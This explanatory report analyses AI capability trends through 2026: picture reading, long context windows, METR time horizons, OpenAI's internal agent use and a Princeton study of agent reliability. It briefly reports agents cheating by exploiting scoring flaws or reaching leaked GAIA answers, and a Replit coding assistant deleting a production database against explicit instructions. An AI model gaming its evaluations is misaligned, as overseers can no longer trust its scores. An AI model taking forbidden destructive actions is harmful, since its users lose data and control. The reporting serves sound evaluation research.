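Humanity's First Exam can't measure how common the weakness is, because it includes only questions that some model had already got wrong. A model that misreads 2% of simple pictures in everyday use could easily misread 10% of pictures selected this way. Trends are more reliable for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were both released after the questions were selected, than for Google's models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was used in the selection.

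| Strict score (all sixteen answers right) | Mathematical and symbolic | Picture reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (by February 2026) | 80.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (by November 2026) | 97.5% | 69.9% |

Picture reading was weaker in every row but was improving quickly, which is consistent with a lag. At OpenAI, picture reading in November was nearly as good as mathematics had been in September. At Google, it was still below the mathematics score from February. These lags, a few months at OpenAI and more than eight at Google, are rough estimates because the two kinds of question may not be equally hard and there are only 51 groups of picture questions. More thinking can't explain OpenAI's gain, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 83.7% on pictures at low effort, ten points higher than its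 predecessor scored at a much higher effort setting.

The clock scores support the same conclusion. They are a useful check because ClockBench was built from clock designs rather than from questions that models had failed. The scores rose 37 points in the first six months and 16 in the next six, which could be an early sign of a ceiling. But GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer among the best models at simple tasks. Its overall strict score on Humanity's First Exam is 54.2%, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra, so its 66.7% on ClockBench probably underestimates what the newest models can do with clocks.

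Some kinds of visual perception may still be much further behind. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has tasks that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting tangled loops. In July 2026, the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 tasks (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. All six models predate GPT-6 Astra, so it is too early to call this a plateau. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' test of scientific images with 64%.

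At the other extreme, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% in February on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and charts. Stanford HAI puts the best human experts at 88.6%. A forecast about "vision" would therefore need to specify the kind of visual task.

The evidence so far favors a lag over a plateau in reading clocks and simple pictures. Testing each new model over another year on the same clocks and the exam's 432 unpublished questions would help check that conclusion. If clock scores stayed near 70% while scores on new mathematics tests kept rising, a plateau would become the better explanation.

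### What a forecaster could have known in early 2025

A forecaster in early 2025 could have predicted that reasoning would improve faster than visual perception. Reasoning models had been out for a few months, and mathematics had plenty of problems with answers that a computer could check. There was also direct evidence that reasoning didn't fix vision. In a 2025 study by Saxena and colleagues, summarized by Stanford HAI, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 correctly answered 80% of questions about pictures of calendars but correctly read only about 5% of the clocks.

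The speed of progress would have been much harder to predict. Neither FrontierMath Tier 4 nor ARC-AGI-3 existed yet, and a few months of results from reasoning models couldn't show how far the method would go. A forecaster could also have wrongly taken the clock result as proof that this kind of model would never learn to read a dial. One who expected longer thinking to help everywhere would have wrongly predicted that clocks would soon be as easy as calendars.

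Later data could also mislead forecasters. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* measured how many problems on the easier tiers models could solve over many attempts. GPT-5 solved 46% of them at least once in 32 runs, and Epoch AI had records of models already solving all but one of those. That suggested a ceiling, but only for the models and tools of the time. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on these tiers. In May 2026, bettors on Manifold gave only a 4% chance that any model would reach 90% on Tier 4 by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra reached it four months later.

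## Long context

A context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model accepts at once. Context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025, but the leading models of late 2026 accept no more text than Google's did in 2024. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted much larger windows than these models have. Meanwhile, models have become much better at using the text they accept.

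### Why long inputs are slow and expensive

Apart from what it learned in training, a model can work only with what is in its context window. That includes the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far, the results of any tools and usually the answer itself. By the conversion rates Epoch AI uses, a million tokens is 1,500 to 3,000 pages. If a law office has 3,000 contracts of 10,000 tokens each, a million-token window could hold fewer than 100 of them at once.

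Long inputs are slow mainly because of attention, the step in which a model computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons, so ten times as much text requires a hundred times as many comparisons. That is about half a million comparisons for a thousand tokens and about 500 billion for a million. The model repeats this step in each of its many layers.

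A model also stores intermediate results for every token, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a word. Suppose it has 60 layers, stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, and uses two bytes per number. A million tokens then take up about 246 gigabytes, roughly three times the memory of an Nvidia H100 chip. Each user with a full window needs that much.

In 2026 Epoch AI measured how long several models take to start answering. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an extra 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to the wait when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long and 0.32 seconds when it was a million. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the extra tokens added 0.13 seconds at either length. If the fitted curves continued to 10 million tokens, Sol would take about 19 minutes to start answering and Sonnet 5 a little over two minutes. Epoch AI measured only up to about 900,000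 tokens and treats such extrapolations as a stress test rather than a forecast.

The difference suggests that Anthropic has largely avoided comparing every token with every other. Known ways to do this include having some layers compare each token only with nearby tokens, or with a selection of distant ones. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use full attention in only one layer out of four, which cuts by three quarters the computation that grows with the square of the context length.

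Longer prompts also cost users more. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a 200,000-token prompt costs $2 and a 900,000-token prompt costs $18. Anthropic has no such surcharge, but an agent may reuse its whole history at every step. With Claude Opus 5, 200 steps cost $10 if each reuses 100,000 tokens of stored history (5 cents per step) and $90 if each reuses 900,000 (45 cents per step).

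### Thirty-fold growth, then a plateau

In mid-2023 GPT-4 came in versions that accepted 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Anthropic's Claude 2 accepted 100,000 that July, and Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000 in November. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached one million in February 2024 and later two million.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to models whose context windows were among the ten longest at release. It found that window length grew about 30-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. But most of that growth came early. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached two million tokens in May 2024. The data run to June 2025, and the only later model in them with a longer window is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 10 million. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went back to one million.

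Starting from one million tokens in June 2025, another year of 30-fold growth would have produced windows of 30 million, enough for all the law office's contracts. Even the low end of the interval would have given 10 million. By December 2026 the central trend would have reached about 164 million. The actual figures are far lower:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
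| GPT-6 Astra | September | 1,050,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 1,048,576 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 1,048,576 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 1 million |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November | 1 million |

OpenAI limits the input to GPT-6 Astra to 922,000 tokens, which leaves room for an answer of up to 128,000. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic*, and those for Carbon and Neon from AI Toolbox (2026) and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Argon has an unusually high output limit of a million tokens, but 杨 (2026) notes in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* that its input, reasoning and output share one window of that size. Smaller models have caught up too. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens even for Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's smallest model.

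Google's Gemini 4 models launched with context windows of 1 million tokens, although some people had still expected a jump. AInauten's *Gemini 4 Could Feature a 10-Million-Token Context Window* passed on that speculation after Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported its second-quarter earnings.

### Kai Williams's forecast

The journalist Kai Williams made a better forecast in Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), giving an 80% chance that frontier models' context windows would stay around one million tokens. Williams argued that longer windows run into the limits of the usual model design, and that shorter ones are cheaper and work just as well for most tasks. The main exception was coding models, which Williams thought might need to read an entire codebase.

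With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the forecast looks almost certain to come true. Williams also wrote that windows would stay about the same over the year, which is only partly right. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's standard window was 200,000 tokens, with a million available in beta for some models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted 400,000. Both companies have since moved to about a million, while Google's window didn't grow. The prediction therefore holds for the longest window at any of the three companies, but not if it means that each company's window would stay within 50% of its old size.

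Williams's point about usefulness has held up better than the one about design. Sonnet 5 slows down hardly any faster at a million tokens than at 100,000, yet Anthropic has not offered a longer window. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally starts condensing its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of what GPT-5.6 accepts. Epoch AI reports that senior OpenAI employees have advised users against raising that limit. If longer windows were very useful for coding, OpenAI would have good reason to let Codex use GPT-5.6's full window by default.

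### How researchers test the use of a window

A model may accept a million tokens and still miss most of what they contain. In the oldest common test, needle in a haystack, a model must answer a question about one sentence inserted into a long, unrelated text. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes a version in which the needle is writing advice from a college classmate and the question asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate, so a model can pass by matching words. The test had saturated by 2025, with top models scoring close to 100%.

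In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), a long conversation contains several similar passages, and the model must reproduce a specific one. For example, the user might have asked for eight poems on the same subject, and the model would have to reproduce the third without confusing it with the others. Easier versions have two or four passages.

Other tests require reasoning over much of the text. In Fiction.liveBench, the model answers questions about the events of a long story. In Graphwalks, it traces paths outward from a starting point in a large network of links. Longer Graphwalks texts contain larger networks, so scores could fall because the problem is harder rather than because the text is longer.

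For a law office, finding the end date of one contract is close to a needle test, and finding the third of eight similar amendments is close to MRCR. Working out which contracts conflict requires comparing details from all of them, and a high score on either of the simpler tests doesn't show that a model can do this.

### Effective context length

A model's effective context length is the longest input at which it still answers with a given accuracy. Epoch AI estimated this length for 80% accuracy, using Fiction.liveBench and the two-passage version of MRCR. For each model and benchmark, it fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found where the line crossed 80%. It then averaged each model's two results.

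| Model | Released | Context window | Effective length at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

Llama 4 Scout had by far the longest window in the table but the shortest effective length. OpenAI's o3 had a window one-fiftieth as long, but its effective length at this accuracy was about 270 times as long.

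Epoch AI found that the effective length of the top models rose more than 250-fold in nine months. The improvement is less dramatic than it sounds, because a modest gain in accuracy can multiply the effective length. For example, if effective length is the longest input at which a model scores at least 80%, a model that scores 75% at 1,000 tokens and loses ten points with every tenfold increase in length has an effective length of about 320 tokens. A successor that scores 24 points higher at 1,000 tokens and declines at the same rate from there has an effective length of about 79,000 tokens, 250 times as long.

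The rate is also very uncertain, although the data are good evidence that models were getting better at using long texts. Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. The record rose about 128-fold from Gemini 1.5 Pro to the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only about 21-fold if that last model is excluded. The 877,000 figure is partly an extrapolation, because Fiction.liveBench stopped at 192,000 tokens. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same version date in their names have effective lengths of about 123,000 and 13,600 tokens. This may be partly because Epoch AI had to estimate some models' results on one benchmark from their results on the other.

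### Context rot and what has changed

In July 2025 Chroma published the best-known study of how models get worse as their input grows, an effect it called context rot. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3. The researchers kept the question and the needle (the sentence containing the answer) fixed and varied only the amount of irrelevant text around them. Accuracy fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question, and when the text contained distractors, which resemble the needle but don't answer the question, such as a professor's advice when the question was about a classmate's. When Claude models failed, they tended to respond that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

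Chroma's study has a stronger design than Graphwalks because it separates length from difficulty. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it benefits if companies believe that long context windows can't replace search, but it also released its code for others to check. The study's main weakness as a guide today is its age, since newer models have replaced all 18 models it tested.

Long-context scores have risen a lot since then. In mid-2025, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 80% on the eight-passage version of MRCR only with inputs of 8,000 tokens, according to Epoch AI. In spring 2026, AI Central's *The million token models* gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 78.3% at one million tokens on MRCR v2, a later version of the test. Gemini, which had the same advertised context window, scored 26.3% at that length, about a third as high.

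The 2025 and 2026 figures show a large improvement, but not its exact rate. MRCR scores depend on the version of the test, the number of similar passages and how long the model may reason. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so a million tokens can be more text for one model than for another. Some sources average scores over a range of lengths, while others report the score at one length. If a model scores 95%, 90%, 80%, 65% and 50% as the input doubles from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, one source could correctly report 76% "up to 128,000" and another 50% "at 128,000."

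Context rot persists. Even Opus 4.6 scored only 78.3% at full length. AI Central also cites HELMET, a Princeton benchmark on which most models got worse at summarizing beyond 32,000 tokens. In newer models the decline should start later and be less steep, but users still need to measure it on their own documents.

### What took the place of longer windows

Developers have several ways to work with more text than fits in a context window. One is compaction, in which the model replaces older material with a summary and continues from there. An agent can do this repeatedly, so a task can run far past the window's limit, but a summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

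In retrieval, software splits the documents into passages, finds those most relevant to a question and gives the model only those. If the law office wants the end date of one contract, 20 passages of 500 tokens will probably be enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, reading the 20 passages would cost 8 cents, and reading all 30 million tokens would cost $240 if a context window could hold them.

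Retrieval is a poor fit for finding conflicts among all 3,000 contracts, because no search can identify in advance which passages matter. An agent can instead use a file as memory, reading the contracts in batches and recording 200 tokens of key terms for each one. The file has 600,000 tokens, which fits in a single window, and the office pays the $240 only once. The agent will miss any conflict that depends on a clause omitted from the file.

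Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and using its own notes to improve its work. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model that each do part of a job. A thousand subagents with context windows of a million tokens each could hold a billion tokens in total, although no single subagent would see all of them.

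Gemini 4 Argon helped Google restructure tens of millions of lines of code in its Chrome browser in weeks instead of months, 杨 reports. At Epoch AI's rate of ten tokens per line, that is at least 100 million tokens, or about 100 times Argon's context window. 杨 doesn't explain how the engineers divided the work, but the model cannot have read all the code at once. Williams thought longer windows were most likely to appear in coding, which is also the field where developers have done the most without them.

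One of the guest forecasters in *17 predictions for AI in 2026* agreed that context windows would stay near a million tokens, but mainly because companies were getting better results from managing what goes into them. According to a reply in the same Understanding AI discussion, poor performance on long texts creates demand for tools such as compaction, which in turn make improving that performance less urgent.

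This plateau therefore looks more like a loss of interest than a technical limit. Google once sold a two-million-token window but dropped it, and Meta offered one of 10 million tokens. Cost is part of the explanation, but it could fall. Epoch AI measured the part of the delay that grows with the square of the input's length and found it 59% smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. If long inputs keep getting cheaper, developers could come to prefer keeping an agent's whole history in its window over summarizing it, and windows could start growing again.

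Someone deciding whether to wait for a better model is usually better off forecasting how well AI will do the job than how large the context window will be. In mid-2025 the law office could have correctly predicted that windows would stay near a million tokens and still wrongly concluded that AI would not be able to work through its archive. It could instead have forecast, for example, the share of known conflicts that an AI system would find in a test set of contracts, using whatever combination of reading, searching and note-taking works best.

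## Tool use and long tasks

An AI system that reads 3,000 contracts in batches and keeps notes on them has to take hundreds of steps without losing track of the job. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps, and could not reliably do even a remote assistant's work. By November 2026, the best agents could complete some software tasks that take a person a week. But in OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work, agents failed more than half the time on tasks that take a person an afternoon.

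### How an agent works

Suppose a company asks an agent to move a traveler's flight from Tuesday to Wednesday. The scaffold gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as a flight search and the traveler's calendar, with instructions for using each one. The model writes a command, such as a search for Wednesday flights to Chicago. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's context window. The model uses them to write its next command, and the loop repeats until the model marks the job as finished or reaches a limit on time or spending.

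Tools give a model information that it can't deduce however well it reasons, such as which flights have free seats. Tools also let an agent check whether its last step worked. If a flight search fails because the agent wrote the date in the wrong format, it can read the error message, correct the date and search again.

Correcting mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent has an independent 2% chance at each step of making a mistake that would ruin the task, it will finish a 50-step task 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs three out of four of those mistakes, it will finish 78% of the time, and the number of steps it can complete with 50% success rises from 34 to 138. Getting better at correcting mistakes can multiply the length of task an agent can handle, which helps explain how time horizons can double every few months. But some mistakes can't be repaired. For example,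 an agent that cancels a traveler's Tuesday flight before checking whether Wednesday's flight has seats may leave the traveler with no flight.

### Operating a computer

Many programs offer no commands that a model can call directly, so an agent has to use the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. The best scores on OSWorld, which tests this, have risen from about 12% to 66.3%, and the best score on a newer version, OSWorld Verified, reached 87.4% in September 2026. Because the two versions differ, the gap between the last two scores is only a rough measure of progress. The newer version will probably saturate soon, since fewer than 13 points remain.

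Better image recognition probably contributed to this rise, because an agent has to find the right button on the screen and notice whether clicking it did anything. Developers can also easily train agents on such tasks, since a program can check whether a file or setting is correct.

Even agents that score 87.4% are unreliable on longer jobs. If an agent succeeds at each task 87% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it will complete a job of ten such tasks only 25% of the time.

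### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. Until November 2026, METR based them on 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the longest of which take a person about 30 hours. Each task has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR sets a task's length by averaging the times of the people who complete it. It could not get usable times for 29% of the tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

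When a new model comes out, METR chooses a scaffold by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. METR uses both software and staff review to find runs in which the agent cheated, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another problem and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. By the same standard, finding the end date of each of 3,000 contracts is a short task repeated 3,000 times.

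By early 2026, the best models were completing most of METR's tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.6's central estimate was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks in METR's November update, and the judgment tasks that people still do better than models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. That fits a work week, but the interval for Opus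 4.6 is so wide that many other rates would fit too.

The main weakness of the new figures is that most of the human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler found that even on the older tasks, counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate would also be wrong if the errors grow with task length. For example, if experts estimate day-long tasks correctly but guess twice the true time for week-long ones, the trend will include one doubling that didn't happen.

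*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending. The reasoning was that a developer can multiply a small part of its budget many times over, but a large part can't grow much faster than the whole budget. The November figures show no slowdown, but the prediction extends through 2027.

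### Why a tenfold rise isn't always the same gain

A tenfold rise in the horizon takes less improvement at some task lengths than at others, because tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found this by estimating each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it, then fitting a flexible curve to show how difficulty rises with human time. METR's standard method instead assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

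To check the result, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the outcomes in each group from the other four. Their two methods did better than a standard straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement was on older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all the methods fitted almost the same curve.

Difficulty could level off in a similar way among longer tasks. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement in ability could extend the time horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty instead rises steeply after a week, the horizon could appear to plateau even while the underlying ability keeps improving at the same pace as before.

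Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published trend almost exactly (R² = 0.996). This is good evidence that the trend reflects real, steady progress, even though the number of hours can be misleading.

### Other kinds of work

In 2025, METR compared time horizons in several kinds of work and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues imply 2025 horizons of about two hours for software and 90 seconds for using a computer, an 80-fold difference.

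Growth rates differed less than levels, but the differences compound over time. In the OECD scenario where current rates continue, the horizon for using a computer grows from about 90 seconds to over a month by mid-2030, or at least 12 doublings. The horizon for driving without intervention grows from about 90 minutes to one day, or no more than about four doublings. A forecaster can therefore use the general shape of METR's software trend for another kind of work, but the doubling time may differ.

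For some work, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human completion time only weakly predicted AI success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of jobs. If an agent fails at ten-minute tasks almost as often as at two-hour ones, its time horizon means little, and it is better to track its success rate.

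### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research covers tasks that people needed done, rather than tasks written for a test. By OpenAI's estimates, the success rate between March and October doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks that would take four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes, a task counts as a success if the agent completes it without human intervention. OpenAI updated its methodology for this comparison.

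This definition of success makes the figures depend partly on how researchers behave. If a researcher gives an agent one sentence of advice after ten minutes, the task no longer counts as a success, even if the agent would have finished alone. Researchers who supervise several agents at once may intervene less often, which could raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers often run several agents at once.

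The choice of tasks can matter just as much. Suppose a team used agents only for watching training runs, where they succeed 79% of the time, and for writing code to run finished models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If watching training runs went from 10% to 50% of the agents' tasks, their overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52%, even though they had not improved at either kind of task.

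The figures could also understate the improvement, because researchers tend to trust better agents with harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often, so the figures are somewhat more likely to understate the improvement than to exaggerate it. OpenAI could settle the question by saving a sample of tasks in their original state and giving them to each new agent.

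The September report also announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern," which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with October's 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because a system that can do some tasks of a given length can still fail at most others of that length, especially poorly defined ones.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents often fail. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. OpenAI sells these agents, and its researchers don't pay list prices, so other companies may find the agents less worthwhile.

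### Do benchmarks exaggerate time horizons?

Naam claims that benchmark horizons at 80% success are 33 to 41 times too long. According to Faisal, this claim is based on real horizons of about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding benchmark horizons are about six and nine hours. Naam also argues that the gap is growing because OpenAI's real horizon is rising slowly.

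The OpenAI figures allow a rough check. The table uses the kind of curve METR fits, drawn through the success rates for the two ranges of task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

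The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes, and the same data can support both optimists and pessimists. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rose by less than a third, but the 80% figures are less certain because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than two hours.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the general capability index used to infer the benchmark horizons may be the wrong measure. But a large gap remains without the index. If METR's estimate of a work week for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figures, it is about 18 times OpenAI's 50% horizon in October.

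Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its agents may well complete longer tasks. But this would not explain the gap at the other two companies, because Naam compares each company's record with its own models' benchmark results.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. No agent can complete a request if the data is missing or the idea behind it doesn't work. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon in October for the remaining tasks would be 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about an hour and a quarter. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of two to five, which is much less than 33. They would also weaken the claim of slow growth, because with 15% of tasks impossible in both months, the 80% horizon would have doubled from 17 minutes to 34.

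Part of the gap may also come from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project, and says they probably take longer than an expert would in a regular job. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, an hour in its data represents more work than an hour in METR's. A threefold difference in speed, combined with some impossible tasks, could account for much of the gap, but nobody has measured the speed difference or counted the impossible tasks.

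The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences between tests and jobs. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and contain everything the agent needs, while requests at work are often vague and depend on earlier conversations. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general capability index.

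Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that a benchmark horizon of a week doesn't mean a company can hand over a week of work. It is much weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving at real work, which matters a great deal for a forecast. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon on a company's own tasks is 16 minutes, and the company wants to know when it will reach four hours. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take about 14 months. If it grew as fast as OpenAI's 50% horizon, it would take 20 months, and if it grew as fast as OpenAI's 80% horizon, about six years. The company can narrow this range by keeping a fixed set of its own tasks and running each new agent on them.

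## Reliability

A company that tests new agents on a fixed set of tasks should run each task several times, because an agent may get it right once and wrong the next time. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for businesses gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that an average success rate leaves out much of what users need to know. The study is the most detailed measurement so far of whether agents become more reliable as they become more accurate.

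### The Princeton study

The researchers, based at Princeton University, used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

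The team planned to run each task five times under identical conditions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero on models that supported this. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors that change with server load. The team also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used GPT-4o to check the records for broken rules.

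From these runs they calculated twelve measures, each between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means | Change over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on every run | Little |
| | Mix of actions | Same kinds of action on every run | Little, from a fairly high level |
| | Order of actions | Same sequence on every run | Little |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time on every run | Little |
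| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | Most models near the maximum |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when formats change | Most models near the maximum |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when instructions are reworded | Modest gains in the latest models |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | Clear rise |
| | Discrimination | More confidence on successes than on failures | Rise on τ-bench, none on GAIA |
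| | Brier score | Small squared error in stated confidence | Rise, mainly on τ-bench |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks with broken rules | Clear rise |
| | Harm severity | Broken rules do little damage | Mostly minor harm throughout |

The most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations were rare, but one can outweigh many successes. In July 2025, a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to change it.

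The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and the team reports safety separately. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. CausaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* reports that, in a February 2026 preprint covering 14 models, accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by about 0.03. CausaLens sells AI agents and promotes its own approach to reliability, but Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, gives the same ratio, reporting that reliability improved at half the rate of accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh the rate on the other. Kahn assigns the one-seventh to customer service, but it probably belongs to GAIA, where the researchers found the smaller reliability gains.

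Those slopes are also out of date, because the team later corrected the study. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, describes an error in the formula for outcome consistency and three ways agents could find GAIA's answers. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, the benchmark's name appeared in file paths, and some agents went straight to websites that had copied the answers.

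The tracker's newest results are for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability again rose slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no results yet for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so we can't tell from it whether the large gains of late 2026 changed the pattern.

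### Can better accuracy lower consistency?

The outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task. A task solved five times out of five scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, because the outcome never changes. The faulty formula in the preprint gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

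Rising accuracy can therefore lower the score. Suppose an old agent always solves 20 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 80. Its accuracy is 20% and its outcome consistency is 1. A new agent always solves those 20 and 40 more, and it solves each of the remaining 40 in 80% of attempts. It is at least as good on every task and its accuracy is 92%, but its consistency is only 0.74.

Some of this is intentional. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, that they designed the measures so that accuracy gains would not automatically raise reliability. They wanted to capture how agents fail rather than how often. Consistent failure has some value, since a user can give someone else the tasks that an agent always fails, but few people would describe an agent that never succeeds as reliable.

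This also complicates the study's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. Smaller models may also score well on consistency because they fail the same tasks every time. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists an outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA for both an agent with 12.9% accuracy and one with 79.2%.

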